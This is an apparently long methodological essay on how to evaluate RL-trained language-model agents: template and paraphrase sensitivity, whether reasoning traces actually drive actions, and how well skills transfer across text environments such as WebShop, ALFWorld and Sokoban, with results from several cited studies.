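Yuan and colleagues call their method, MIFO, "template-robust" because its average score beats its rivals' under all three of the other templates, but that average still falls by 3 to 13 points. The loss is hard to interpret because the templates differ in what they tell the model to do. It is smallest under the template that still tells the model to think in a marked place, and largest when the prompt doesn't include an instruction to reason. Without a template, MIFO's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 54.8 to 22.9 percent. Some of that drop may be a scoring problem, because a bare question doesn't specify where the model should put its answer.

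Liu and colleagues tested the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, it did best with no template, worse with Qwen's template and worst with DeepSeek's think-then-answer template. After MIFO training the order was reversed, though that test used a template closely resembling DeepSeek's instead of the original. The two studies used different benchmarks, so their scores can't be compared directly. But training with a long reasoning template seems to have reversed which templates work best for this model, and a single score before and after training would not have shown this.

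### Checking the starting model too

A drop under a new template can mean very different things depending on how the starting model does with it. Suppose training raises an agent's score from 20 to 80 percent under the training template, and the trained agent then scores 50 under a new one. If the starting model scored 10 under the new template, training added 40 points there, and most of the improvement survived. If the starting model scored 50, training added nothing for anyone who uses the new template. The trained agent's scores are identical in both cases. The useful quantity is the gain under each template:

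gain(p) = S(e, p, trained weights) − S(e, p, starting weights)

*PromptRL* (2026) makes this kind of check on image generators. After reinforcement learning, one model scored 0.92 on a standard test with the original prompts but 0.81 with paraphrases. Before that training, the model did at least as well with the paraphrases as with the originals, so its sensitivity to wording came from the training and not from harder prompts.

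Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, provide the same comparison for agents. They took 226 ALFWorld goals, such as "put a book in sidetable", and reworded them in 29 ways to make 6,554 new instructions. Only the goal changed, and the rest of the template stayed the same. They tested Qwen2.5 models before and after training with four reinforcement learning algorithms. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the success rates in percent and the gains in points were:

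| Training | Original goals | Reworded goals | Gain, original | Gain, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 15.3 | – | – |
| PPO | 86.0 | 49.8 | 61.8 | 34.5 |
| GRPO | 75.8 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 35.6 |
| GiGPO | 95.8 | 61.8 | 71.6 | 46.5 |
| StraTA | 92.1 | 62.5 | 67.9 | 47.2 |

Between 56 and 70 percent of the gain survived the rewording. The rest depended on how the goal was phrased, and rewording the goals changed the ranking of the algorithms. PPO beat GRPO by 10 points on the original goals but trailed it by 1 on the reworded ones. Larger models without this training were also sensitive to phrasing. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model fell from 80.7 to 63.8 percent. All the trained models in these rewording tests have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the much larger agents now in use may respond differently.

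### Why a drop doesn't prove that nothing was learned

Replacing object names with synonyms caused most of the drop in success in Kim and colleagues' tests. The GiGPO agent succeeded about 89 percent of the time when the object names stayed the same, and 87 percent when the new wording only added detail, as in "hardcover book". When the goal used "novel" instead of "book", success fell to 12 percent.

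After training, the agents could still match synonyms to objects. When Kim and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter models a full list of object names and asked which one a synonym referred to, the models chose correctly nearly 80 percent of the time, about as often as before training. But in the game, they often saw the right object and left it where it was. Some hesitation is reasonable, because the synonym gives slightly less information than the original goal, which uses the game's exact label. An agent that is looking for a novel and finds a book can't be sure that there isn't an object labelled "novel" in the next drawer.

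Kim and colleagues then wrote a small program that tracks which objects the agent has seen. Once it estimates that a better match is unlikely enough to still be hidden, it replaces the unfamiliar word in the goal with the game's own label, without changing the model's weights. With the program, the GiGPO agent's success on synonyms rose from 12 to 58 percent, and its overall success on reworded goals rose from 61.8 to 77.4 percent. The untrained model's overall success rose only from 15.3 to 18.3 percent, because it mostly couldn't do the tasks even with the original words. The trained agent had learned to do them, and much of its apparent lack of ability was a failure to connect one noun with another.

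## Measuring whether the written reasoning responds to the situation

Rewording a prompt tests what an agent does, but a claim that the agent has learned to reason is also about the text it writes before acting. Researchers often support such claims by printing a few reasoning traces, as Shu and colleagues did for each of their games.

The traces printed in a paper are weak evidence because someone chose them. Testing an agent eight times on each of 256 levels produces 2,048 traces. If only 1 in 100 contains an insight about a trapped box, a researcher still has about 20 examples to choose from. Even a typical trace could be stock text that the agent writes in nearly every situation, or the agent might choose the same action without it. Researchers can test for stock text by measuring how much the traces depend on the situation. They can test whether the agent uses a trace by changing it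 and seeing whether the action changes. They can also check what the model wrote before training, because a pattern that was already there can't have emerged during training.

### Reflection before training

Self-reflection, in which a model stops to check or redo its own work, is the pattern researchers most often describe as emerging. *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for it in base models, using 40,000 replies to 500 mathematics questions from each model. It searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again" but left out "wait", which models often write without checking anything. The phrases appeared in models from the Qwen2.5, Rho-Math and DeepSeek-Math families, most often in Qwen2.5.

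Much of this reflection did not help. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the phrases appeared in replies that ended with a wrong answer. In one reply, the 7-billion-parameter version reached the correct answer, 12, then reconsidered and changed it to 4.

In their later paper, Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that became DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the pilot study hadn't covered. They counted a reply as reflective only if both a phrase search and GPT-4o-mini flagged it. The base model already reflected on a fair number of questions. In a reply about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking", started again and reached a correct formula.

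DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so training increased reflection. To test whether reflection helped, the researchers sampled 100 replies to each question on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes reflected, and compared the accuracy of replies with and without reflection. In nearly half of the comparisons, the replies with reflection were no more accurate. This may understate the value of reflection, since a model may be more likely to check its work when an attempt is going badly.

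The pilot study also trained a Qwen2.5-3B base model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. For the first 88 steps, the model mostly learned to finish in time and use the format. After that, it tried more equations per reply and answered correctly more often. The researchers conclude that training turned ineffective retries into effective ones.

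If they are right, the model learned something real, but a trace from after training would not show it, because retries already appeared in the traces before training. Claiming that reflection "emerged" requires counting reflective phrases in the starting model's output under the same prompt, and that count depends on which phrases are searched for. The pilot found no reflective phrases in Llama-3.1-8B's output, but the later paper, which used a different list, reports that Llama models often write "think again".

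### Variety and dependence

Researchers who train agents often monitor entropy, which measures how varied a model's text is, on the assumption that healthy reasoning stays varied. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, published in April 2026, show that this can be misleading. They start from a standard identity in information theory:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

X is everything the model has read before it starts a trace, and Z is the trace. H(Z) is the total variety of traces across all situations. H(Z|X) is the variety that remains when the situation stays the same, so it is high if the model writes something different each time it is given the same map. I(X;Z), the mutual information, is how much can be learned from a trace about the situation that produced it. It is also the variety that comes from differences between situations, so H(Z) is the sum of I(X;Z) and H(Z|X).

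Suppose there are two equally common situations. One agent writes trace *a* or *b* at random in the first situation, and *c* or *d* at random in the second. Its traces have 2 bits of total variety, of which 1 bit comes from the situation and 1 bit is random. Another agent writes *a* or *b* at random in both situations, so its traces have 1 bit of variety, all of it random. H(Z|X) measures only the random part, so it is 1 bit for both agents, even though the second agent's reasoning does not depend on the situation. Wang and colleagues use the term "template collapse" for reasoning that still varies in wording but no longer depends on the situation.

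### Matching traces to situations

Mutual information is impossible to calculate exactly for long texts, so the researchers estimate it by asking which situation a trace came from. For each trace, the software calculates how likely the model would be to write that same text in every situation in the batch. It then guesses the situation with the highest likelihood. With invented numbers for three situations, the result might be:

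| Trace written in | Likelihood in A | Likelihood in B | Likelihood in C | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | A, correct |
| B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 | B, correct |
| C | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | A, wrong |

The software matches two of three traces, while random guessing would match one in three. If the reasoning had collapsed, the likelihoods in each row would be about equal and accuracy would fall to chance, which is 1/P for P situations, or 1.56 percent for 64 situations.

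A finer measure divides each trace's likelihood in its own situation by its average likelihood across all of them. For the trace from A, the average is 0.033, so the ratio is 2.4. The ratios for B and C are 2 and 1. The average of their base-2 logarithms is about 0.75 bits, out of a possible 1.58. The researchers' version also adjusts for the length of each trace. The identity holds only roughly for such estimates.

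They trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, mainly Qwen2.5-3B, on tasks that included Sokoban, mathematics and web shopping. In ordinary training runs, the reasoning traces began to depend less on the situation well before task success fell, while traces for the same situation remained varied. Some runs had nearly perfect formatting even though their traces depended little on the situation. An agent can therefore keep its reasoning in the required format on every turn while the content becomes less related to the task.

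Across runs with different training settings, the best measure of dependence had a moderate rank correlation of +0.39 with task success. Part of this correlation may come from a training change that raised dependence and success separately. The correlations for the entropy measures were between −0.11 and −0.14, so more varied reasoning went with slightly lower success.

Reasoning that depends heavily on the situation also isn't necessarily good. If an agent just copied the map into every trace, its traces would be very easy to match to their situations. In one of the Sokoban experiments, the software matched 91 percent of traces correctly, but the agent never solved more than 16 percent of levels. Another agent solved 45 percent of levels, though the software matched only 36 percent of its traces. The test is good at detecting stock text, and a low score is a reason to doubt that an agent's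 traces show how it plays, but a high score doesn't establish that the agent used what it wrote.

### Why dependence falls

Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to weak differences in reward. When all the attempts at a Sokoban level earn the same score, the task reward doesn't push the model in any direction. More generally, they show that

size of the push from the task ≤ C × √(variance of the rewards)

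where C is a constant. Other parts of the training continue to push, though. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model and a bonus for varied text, and these act with about the same strength in every situation. When the task's push is weak, the researchers argue, these other pushes dominate and wear away the differences between situations.

To test this, they sorted Sokoban levels by the variance of their rewards and trained four agents, each on a different quarter. Success rates were 21.1, 19.5, 10.7 and 11.0 percent from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, and the measure of dependence fell from 0.95 to 0.73. This is good evidence that weak reward differences contribute to the collapse.

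It is less clear that the added penalty and bonus weaken the reasoning's dependence on the situation. A penalty for moving away from the starting model should also preserve whatever dependence that model had. *RAGEN-2* reports in an appendix that dependence stayed stable in runs that used the penalty or the bonus as a remedy, which is hard to reconcile with either one weakening it.

The researchers' own remedy is to skip uninformative situations. In each round, the software ranks situations by the variance of their rewards and keeps the top ones until they account for 90 percent of the total. If four situations have variances of 6, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, it keeps the first two. The main comparison covers several models and training algorithms:

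| Task | Comparisons | Success rose | Success fell | Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 11 | 10 | 1 | 12.9 → 28.9 |
| FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice) | 11 | 7 | 3 | 67.0 → 77.9 |
| MetaMathQA | 9 | 8 | 1 | 92.6 → 93.2 |
| Countdown | 9 | 5 | 3 | 97.9 → 97.9 |

Filtering helps in Sokoban, although the gain for Qwen2.5-3B trained with PPO ranges from about 3 to 20 points across the paper's experiments. It makes little difference on Countdown, partly because most of the models already solve nearly every problem. In FrozenLake, one image-reading model rose from 19.5 to 79.0 percent, while a model trained with GRPO lost 3 points. The researchers found that filtering works poorly when reward differences are similar in every situation, because it then discards useful data more or less at random. It also stops helping when the ice in FrozenLake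 is so slippery that rewards depend mostly on luck.

### Replacing the reasoning

To find out whether an agent uses its reasoning, researchers can change only the trace while keeping the situation and the model's weights fixed. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) did this in a small file system, where the agent has to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. Occasional messages report that a file's lock has flipped but don't give its new state, so the agent has to work that out from the history. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file when it answered directly, and in 1.4 to 2.3 percent when it reasoned first.

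The researchers then took 400 saved moments per model and varied the text just before the command. These are the shares of attempts that broke the rule:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| A row of dots as long as the reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
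| A correct table of all the locks | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The result with the row of dots rules out the idea that any text of the right length would work. The result with the correct table is more surprising, because the table contains the answer to the hard part of the task, yet both models often moved files that it listed as locked. The models' own reasoning apparently both identified which files were locked and connected the locks to what the agent was allowed to do.

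In another test, Qwen3-8B's actions followed the written reasoning even when the history contradicted it. The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. When the locked history kept its own reasoning, the model never moved the file. With the reasoning from the unlocked history, it moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs, almost as often as when the file was unlocked.

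In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same thing with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which had to fetch a key and open a door in a grid world. When they combined the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that matched the map.

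They also added a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. When the model gave its eventual action a probability below 0.7, the sentence changed its preferred action every time. At 0.95 or above, it still did so in 62.5 percent of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preference in fewer than 10 percent of cases overall. This makes the transplant results harder to interpret, because a model that switches actions after a bare assertion may also be adopting the conclusion of a transplanted trace without following the argument for it.

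Editing a model's written reasoning can overstate how much the model normally relies on it, for a related reason. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B puzzles that required looking up a chain of made-up names. When they changed a name in the model's written steps, the final answer changed to match in 88.2 percent of cases. When they left the text alone and replaced only the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes those words, the answer changed to match in 76.9 percent of cases. They suggest that after a text edit, the model may just be rereading a transcript that is now inconsistent. Their puzzles were artificial, but the gap is a reason to treat results from text edits as upper limits on this reliance.

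### Influence without benefit

An agent can depend heavily on its reasoning and still be better off without it. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models that take camera images and choose driving actions. Replacing a model's reasoning with an incorrect trace cut its navigation score from 72.14 to 11.84 percent. This drop shows only that bad reasoning can ruin a decision, not how much good reasoning helps. Models trained to choose the action first and explain it afterward did better than those trained to think first, but the models differed in training as well as order, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking first.

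The opposite case is a robot arm whose reasoning hardly affects its success. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes out its reasoning before each short series of movements, in *When Reasoning Helps Action*. Its developers had used reinforcement learning partly to tie its actions more closely to its reasoning. Over 100 episodes, the arm succeeded 86 percent of the time with its own reasoning, 89 percent with correct reasoning, 90 percent with gibberish and 91 percent with no reasoning. It also succeeded 91 percent of the time when the researchers reversed the intended action in the text, so that "grasp" became "release".

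With only 100 episodes, a real effect of up to about 10 points could have gone unnoticed. The text had some effect on the movements, since the gripper commands differed from the original ones in 19 to 27 percent of the altered steps, but the changes had no clear relation to the text's content. In a larger set of episodes, when the arm's own reasoning included a plan to grasp or release, the gripper moved as planned 9 percent of the time and the opposite way 15 percent of the time. The rest of the time it barely moved.

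Selected traces from this model, printed next to its success rate, could easily be mistaken for evidence of learned reasoning. In some other models, though, the reasoning does appear to affect behavior. When Karnik and colleagues steered a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, toward more accurate reasoning, its collision rate on a set of difficult simulated drives fell from 15.3 to 10.7 percent.

### Skipping the thinking part

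If we remove the reasoning, which seems like the simplest intervention, the model may just reason somewhere else. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They filled in the thinking section with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and let the model continue from there.

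Without its usual thinking, the model did about as well on two sets of formal proofs, using less than a third of the text. On mathematics and programming, it did worse with one attempt per problem but caught up with many attempts. When the researchers limited both versions to 700 tokens on the AMC 2023 mathematics competition, the version without thinking scored 51.3 percent and the usual version 28.9 percent. At that length, the usual version often has to stop mid-reasoning and guess, so the gap is stronger evidence that interrupting the reasoning hurts than that the reasoning is useless.

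The model also still wrote out a step-by-step solution after the empty thinking part. The experiment shows that it could often do without the long search that normally comes first, but not how well it would do with no written steps. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, notes that models often reason even when told to go straight to the answer.

Training can strengthen a model's tendency to reason outside its thinking part. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that when three models underwent reinforcement learning with the thinking mode switched off, their ordinary replies came to resemble their thinking. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the reply from after training looked more like thinking than the one from before in 94 percent of comparisons. A researcher who trains an agent without a thinking part as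 a control should therefore check whether the reasoning has moved into the rest of the reply. Agents that may output only a command, like those of Mouseli and Moayedi, allow a clearer comparison.

### When the action stays the same

Suppose researchers delete an agent's trace and it still pushes the box to the right. The trace may have been idle, with no effect on the choice. Or the agent may have reached the decision twice, once directly from the map and once in writing, so that either route would have been enough. Deleting the trace can't distinguish these cases. Replacing it with an argument for a different action often can:

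| Trace deleted | Trace replaced with an argument for another action | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Same action | Same action | The trace is idle, or the agent rejected a bad argument |
| Same action | New action | The agent can decide without the trace, but follows it when present |
| Different action | New action | The action depends on what the trace says |
| Different action | Original action | The agent needs to reason, but rejected a bad argument |

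On easy steps, the model probably often favours the same action before and after it writes its reasoning. *ReflAct* (2025) gives an example from ALFWorld, a simulated household, in which Llama-3.1-8B already favoured heating an object before it wrote any thought. Across 134 tasks, writing a thought lowered the average entropy of the model's next action from 1.23 to 0.30. The thought made the choice much more definite, which could help or hurt depending on the thought's quality. A test that recorded only the chosen action would miss this effect if the favoured action stayed the same. *AdaptThink* (2025) finds that thinking brings notable benefits only on hard problems. Deletion tests are therefore most informative when the agent can't easily see the answer, such as in a Sokoban level where the obvious push traps a box.

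The effect of cutting a reasoning trace short also depends on where the cut falls. Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b at points throughout its reasoning and made it choose an action each time. Its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the trace, after an average of six changes. Cutting only the second half would therefore usually leave the action the same, which might suggest that the reasoning had no effect, even though the first half had determined the action.

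### Interventions before and after training

Most of these experiments measure how much a finished model relies on its reasoning, but can't show whether a particular round of training created that reliance. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) comes closer by comparing a model before and after it was trained to judge actions. In each of 400 ALFWorld choices between two actions, the test inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse one. After training, the rate at which the model followed the argument fell from 81.75 to 28.25 percent, and the rate at which it chose correctly rose from 2.25 to 50.75 percent.

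The training clearly changed how the model treats written reasoning. The model may have become better at spotting bad arguments, or it may have come to pay less attention to arguments of any kind. Inserting good arguments on choices the model gets wrong by itself would help show which happened. If it had learned to judge arguments, it would accept the good ones, but if it had learned to ignore its reasoning, it would keep making the same mistakes.

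## Testing trained agents in other environments

Shu and colleagues used one prompt in several games, but with a separate agent for each game. They didn't take any agent from one environment to another, so their game scores don't show whether any agent learned something it could use elsewhere.

To find out, researchers can train an agent in environment A and test it in environment B, where it has never trained. With the starting model as the baseline,

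transfer from A to B = S(B, p, weights trained on A) − S(B, p, starting weights)

Shu and colleagues' agents improved slightly on mathematics and science benchmarks, which is a kind of transfer, but those benchmarks don't involve acting in an environment. A positive result means that something carried over, which might be either skill at planning or a better command of the output format.

### Large gains at home, small gains elsewhere

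Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct in five text environments: ALFWorld, BabyAI, WebShop (a simulated online shop), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) and TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft). In all five, the agents followed the ReAct pattern of reasoning and then acting.

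What the agents learned from easy tasks carried over well to hard ones in the same environment. With training only on easy tasks, the 7B model's success rate on hard WebShop tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5 percent, and the 3B model's rate on hard ALFWorld tasks rose from 8.0 to 82.0 percent. The gain was smaller in SearchQA, where the 7B model's rate rose from 10.4 to 21.1 percent. But the researchers classed tasks as easy or hard by how often the untrained 7B model solved them. Some tasks may have counted as hard because that model kept writing invalid commands, a problem that practice on easy tasks would also fix.

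Much less carried over to new environments. These are the 7B model's scores, in percent:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
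| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

On average, training raised the 7B model's score by 41 points in the environment where it trained and by 3.4 points elsewhere. For the 3B model, the figures were 51 and 3.3.

More than half of the 7B model's net gain in other environments came from BabyAI, where scores rose by 6 to 13 points whether the agent had practised shopping, searching, crafting or housework. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI requires little background knowledge, so skills transfer to it easily. Because the gain hardly depends on what the agent practised, it could also come from something common to all the training, such as writing one clear command per turn.

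The 18-point gain on WebShop after training on SearchQA is better evidence of a skill. In one published example, the untrained model pastes the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the SearchQA agent searches for the key details and picks the right item. Better formatting alone wouldn't explain why training on search helped with shopping about twice as much as training on crafting did. However, both environments have a command called "search", so familiarity with the command may account for part of the gain.

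The BabyAI agent's collapse in WebShop is harder to explain. BabyAI lists the available actions on every turn, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list, which WebShop doesn't provide. But the 3B model had the same BabyAI training, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 percent. Dependence on the list can't fully explain the collapse unless only the larger model developed it.

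### Training in one environment after another

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. The model mostly kept the first skill, with scores in the first environment falling by 2 points on average. The largest loss was 9 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA.

In 15 of the 20 pairs, agents with earlier training in another environment did worse than agents trained only in the second environment. The average difference across all 20 pairs was −2.3 points. Many of the differences are small, but an agent trained first in ALFWorld scored 13 points lower in BabyAI. The researchers report that agents with earlier training generally match or exceed the others, but these results show no general advantage by the end of training. Earlier training may still have made learning faster.

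These experiments mainly measure forgetting, since the agent trains in both environments before its final test. They also show that one set of weights can hold several of these skills. Agents trained in all five environments, either in sequence or with the tasks mixed together, did well across the set. Such an agent is more general than one trained only on Sokoban, but it had trained in every environment where it did well.

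### Losses under a shared template

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used a setup closer to that of *Thinking by Doing*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, Sokoban, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The prompts they print for the four environments use the same tags, list the permitted actions and end with almost the same think-then-act instructions.

The ordinary Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so the researchers prepared two starting models. They trained the first with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which raised its success rate there to 34.4 percent. They trained the second to imitate expert solutions in ScienceWorld and the first model's attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld.

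Further reinforcement learning in one environment raised success there by 20 to 61 points. In the other environments, success fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. For example, training the first model in ALFWorld lowered its WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.2 percent. If a shared template has any effect in a new environment, it should help the agent, so it can't easily explain these losses. The losses are also direct evidence that training with a uniform prompt can make an agent less general.

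Both of these starting models had already been trained on the format, while Xi and colleagues began with ordinary instruction-trained models. This may matter because, if part of the small gain in their study came from learning to write valid replies, models that could already do so would have less to gain. The two studies also differ in models and environments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

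### Which training environments do least harm

Liu and colleagues then looked for properties of a training environment that predict how well an agent does elsewhere. They settled on the amount of information in each state, measured in characters, and the difficulty of planning, measured by the average length of an attempt, with failures counted as 50 steps. To compare training environments, they ranked the resulting agents in each unfamiliar environment and added up the ranks. For the second starting model, the results were:

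| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Sum of ranks elsewhere (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Agents trained in environments with both long states and long attempts did best in other environments. Similarity between the training environment and the new one mattered less than one might expect. ALFWorld has much in common with ScienceWorld, but agents trained in ALFWorld scored 10 percent in ScienceWorld, while those trained in Sokoban scored 13 percent. The starting model scored 18 percent, so both kinds of training lowered the score, Sokoban by less. The Sokoban agents didn't do better elsewhere just because they had learned less. Doubling their training raised their gain in Sokoban from 36 to 68 points but changed their scores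 elsewhere by less than 4.

The researchers acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish a rule about two properties. The character count is also a doubtful measure of information. A 6-by-6 Sokoban map takes about 400 characters in their notation, and the prompt includes the current and previous maps, so most of its 3,114 characters seem to be fixed rules and instructions.

The researchers' experiment with distracting text is a better test. In about half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant sentences to what the agent saw: extra kitchen objects in ALFWorld, advertisements in WebShop, and rubble beyond the walls in Sokoban. Scores in unfamiliar environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.8 points across all 15. But the agent still did worse than its starting model in 14 of the 15, so the distractions mostly reduced the loss.

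Liu and colleagues conclude that richer states cause better generalization. But adding random sentences also varies the otherwise fixed text around the task, so the benefit may come partly from that variety. Adding the same irrelevant sentences to every prompt would help separate the two explanations, because it would lengthen the text without varying it.

### Keeping the thinking step

The same study compared agents that reasoned before acting with agents that wrote only the action. In the training environment, neither had a consistent advantage. In other environments, the agents that reasoned usually did better, sometimes by a lot. After the second model trained in ALFWorld, it succeeded in 30.5 percent of WebShop tasks with thinking and 1.0 percent without. After training in Sokoban, it succeeded in 20.0 percent of ALFWorld tasks with thinking and 9.2 percent without. There were exceptions,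 mostly when the new environment was Sokoban. (The paper also reports falls of more than 200 percent, which are impossible for a success rate, so the raw scores are the ones to use.)

Liu and colleagues infer that having to reason in words keeps a model from relying on shortcuts that work in only one environment. That may be right, but they switched thinking off in both training and testing, and they don't report how the starting models scored without it. If the second starting model already scored close to 1 percent in WebShop without thinking, training in ALFWorld barely lowered its score. The result would then show that thinking helps a model shop, not that training with thinking preserves the ability. To separate these effects, they would need to test each trained agent and its starting model both with and without thinking.

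### When the format is all that carries over

A reply can follow the required format and still be useless. In a Sokoban example from Liu and colleagues, the player stands directly below a box and has a wall on the right. The model correctly describes where the player and the box are, then chooses "right", a permitted action that sends the player into the wall. Training could make a model produce replies like this more reliably without making it better at Sokoban.

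Suppose an invalid command ends the attempt. Total success is then the share of attempts with only valid commands multiplied by the success rate among those attempts, as in the earlier maze calculation. The invented percentages below show how four agents might do in environment B. All but the first trained in environment A, which uses the old format. The new format keeps B's rules and information but has different tags and output instructions.

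| Agent | Old format: valid attempts | Success when valid | Old format: total success | New format: valid attempts | New format: total success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Learned only the format | 90 | 40 | 36 | 50 | 20 |
| Learned only to play better | 50 | 72 | 36 | 50 | 36 |
| Learned both, but keeps using the old tags | 90 | 60 | 54 | 30 | 18 |

The second and third agents have the same total in the old format, so an ordinary transfer study would report a 16-point gain for each. Scoring only valid attempts separates them, because the second agent still succeeds in 40 percent of those and the third in 72 percent. Changing the format in B also separates them, because the second agent loses its whole gain.

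Scoring only valid attempts can hide improvement from training. The starting model's valid attempts may come mostly from short, easy tasks, where it had few chances to issue an invalid command. Once training enables it to get through long tasks without an invalid command, its success rate among valid attempts could fall even if it plays every task better. A fairer method is to let both models reason freely and then restrict their commands to the permitted list, so that every attempt counts.

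Neither Xi and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues divide their transfer results in this way. Xi and colleagues do analyze errors, but they put wrong answer formats in the same category as misunderstood instructions. The size of the format effect is therefore unknown in both studies.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, come closer. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by imitation and another by reinforcement learning to use software tools for simple map searches and calculations, and counted invalid tool calls separately from wrong answers. Both versions performed well when the researchers renamed a field in the command format or changed the layout of the results. The researchers then moved the agents from looking up addresses to registering patients, which involved new tools and vocabulary but the same underlying sequence of steps. The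 imitation-trained agent got much worse, while the reinforcement-trained agent held up better. Since both could handle simple format changes, they probably differed in what they had learned about using tools.

Even the agent trained by reinforcement learning had memorized part of its task. Both agents' accuracy fell sharply when the researchers reversed the required order of two tools, even though the documentation stated the new order. The agents often kept following the old order. An agent can make this mistake using only valid commands, so checking whether its commands are valid would not reveal it.

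### When a real skill doesn't show

The last agent in the invented example could lead a researcher to the opposite error. It plays better than the starting model, but it scores 18 percent in the new format, compared with the starting model's 20, because it keeps writing the old tags. A researcher who looked only at total success would conclude that nothing had carried over.

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* describes a trained agent that kept writing "click" in WebShop after the command had become "press", even though the environment specified which commands were valid. In ScienceWorld, imitation training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 60 to 86. With renamed commands, the trained model averaged 63 and the untrained one 53. The gain shrank from 26 points to 10, but some of that drop probably reflects a habit of using the old names rather than ignorance of the tasks. For the same reason,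 testing an agent in an environment with unfamiliar commands could underestimate its ability.

Some of the losses that Liu and colleagues measured may be of this kind. After training in Sokoban, the first starting model's WebShop score fell from 34.4 to 15.0 percent, while the second model's fell only from 38.3 to 34.0 percent. The second model had earlier been trained to imitate data that included the first model's own WebShop attempts, including the failed ones. Copying such attempts can't teach much about shopping, but it may strengthen a model's grasp of WebShop's pages and commands. If so, the first model may have kept more of its shopping skill than its score suggests. The expert ScienceWorld solutions in the same data could also have helped the second model keep its score.

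A misleading presentation can hide an ability too. In an *AutoEnv* experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the rules of three environments the same but reversed what the agent saw, and scores fell by 69 percent. In a grid world with the symbols for walls and floor swapped, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out the swap after moving through an apparent wall, but never reached the treasure. This test is harsher than an unfamiliar format because the key to the symbols was false.

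One way to avoid underrating an agent is to let it practise the new format first, on tasks unrelated to either environment, and to give the starting model the same practice. The practice has to use the same format as the test, because practice with several formats doesn't guarantee that an agent can handle another. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on seven versions of a tool interface raised scores by 3.0 points on those versions but by only 0.3 on new ones.

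## The controls that would test the claim

One experiment could distinguish between new ability, elicitation, better formatting and dependence on the prompt's wording, and much of it needs no further training. Shu and colleagues could begin by testing the starting model and one of their trained agents under several templates.

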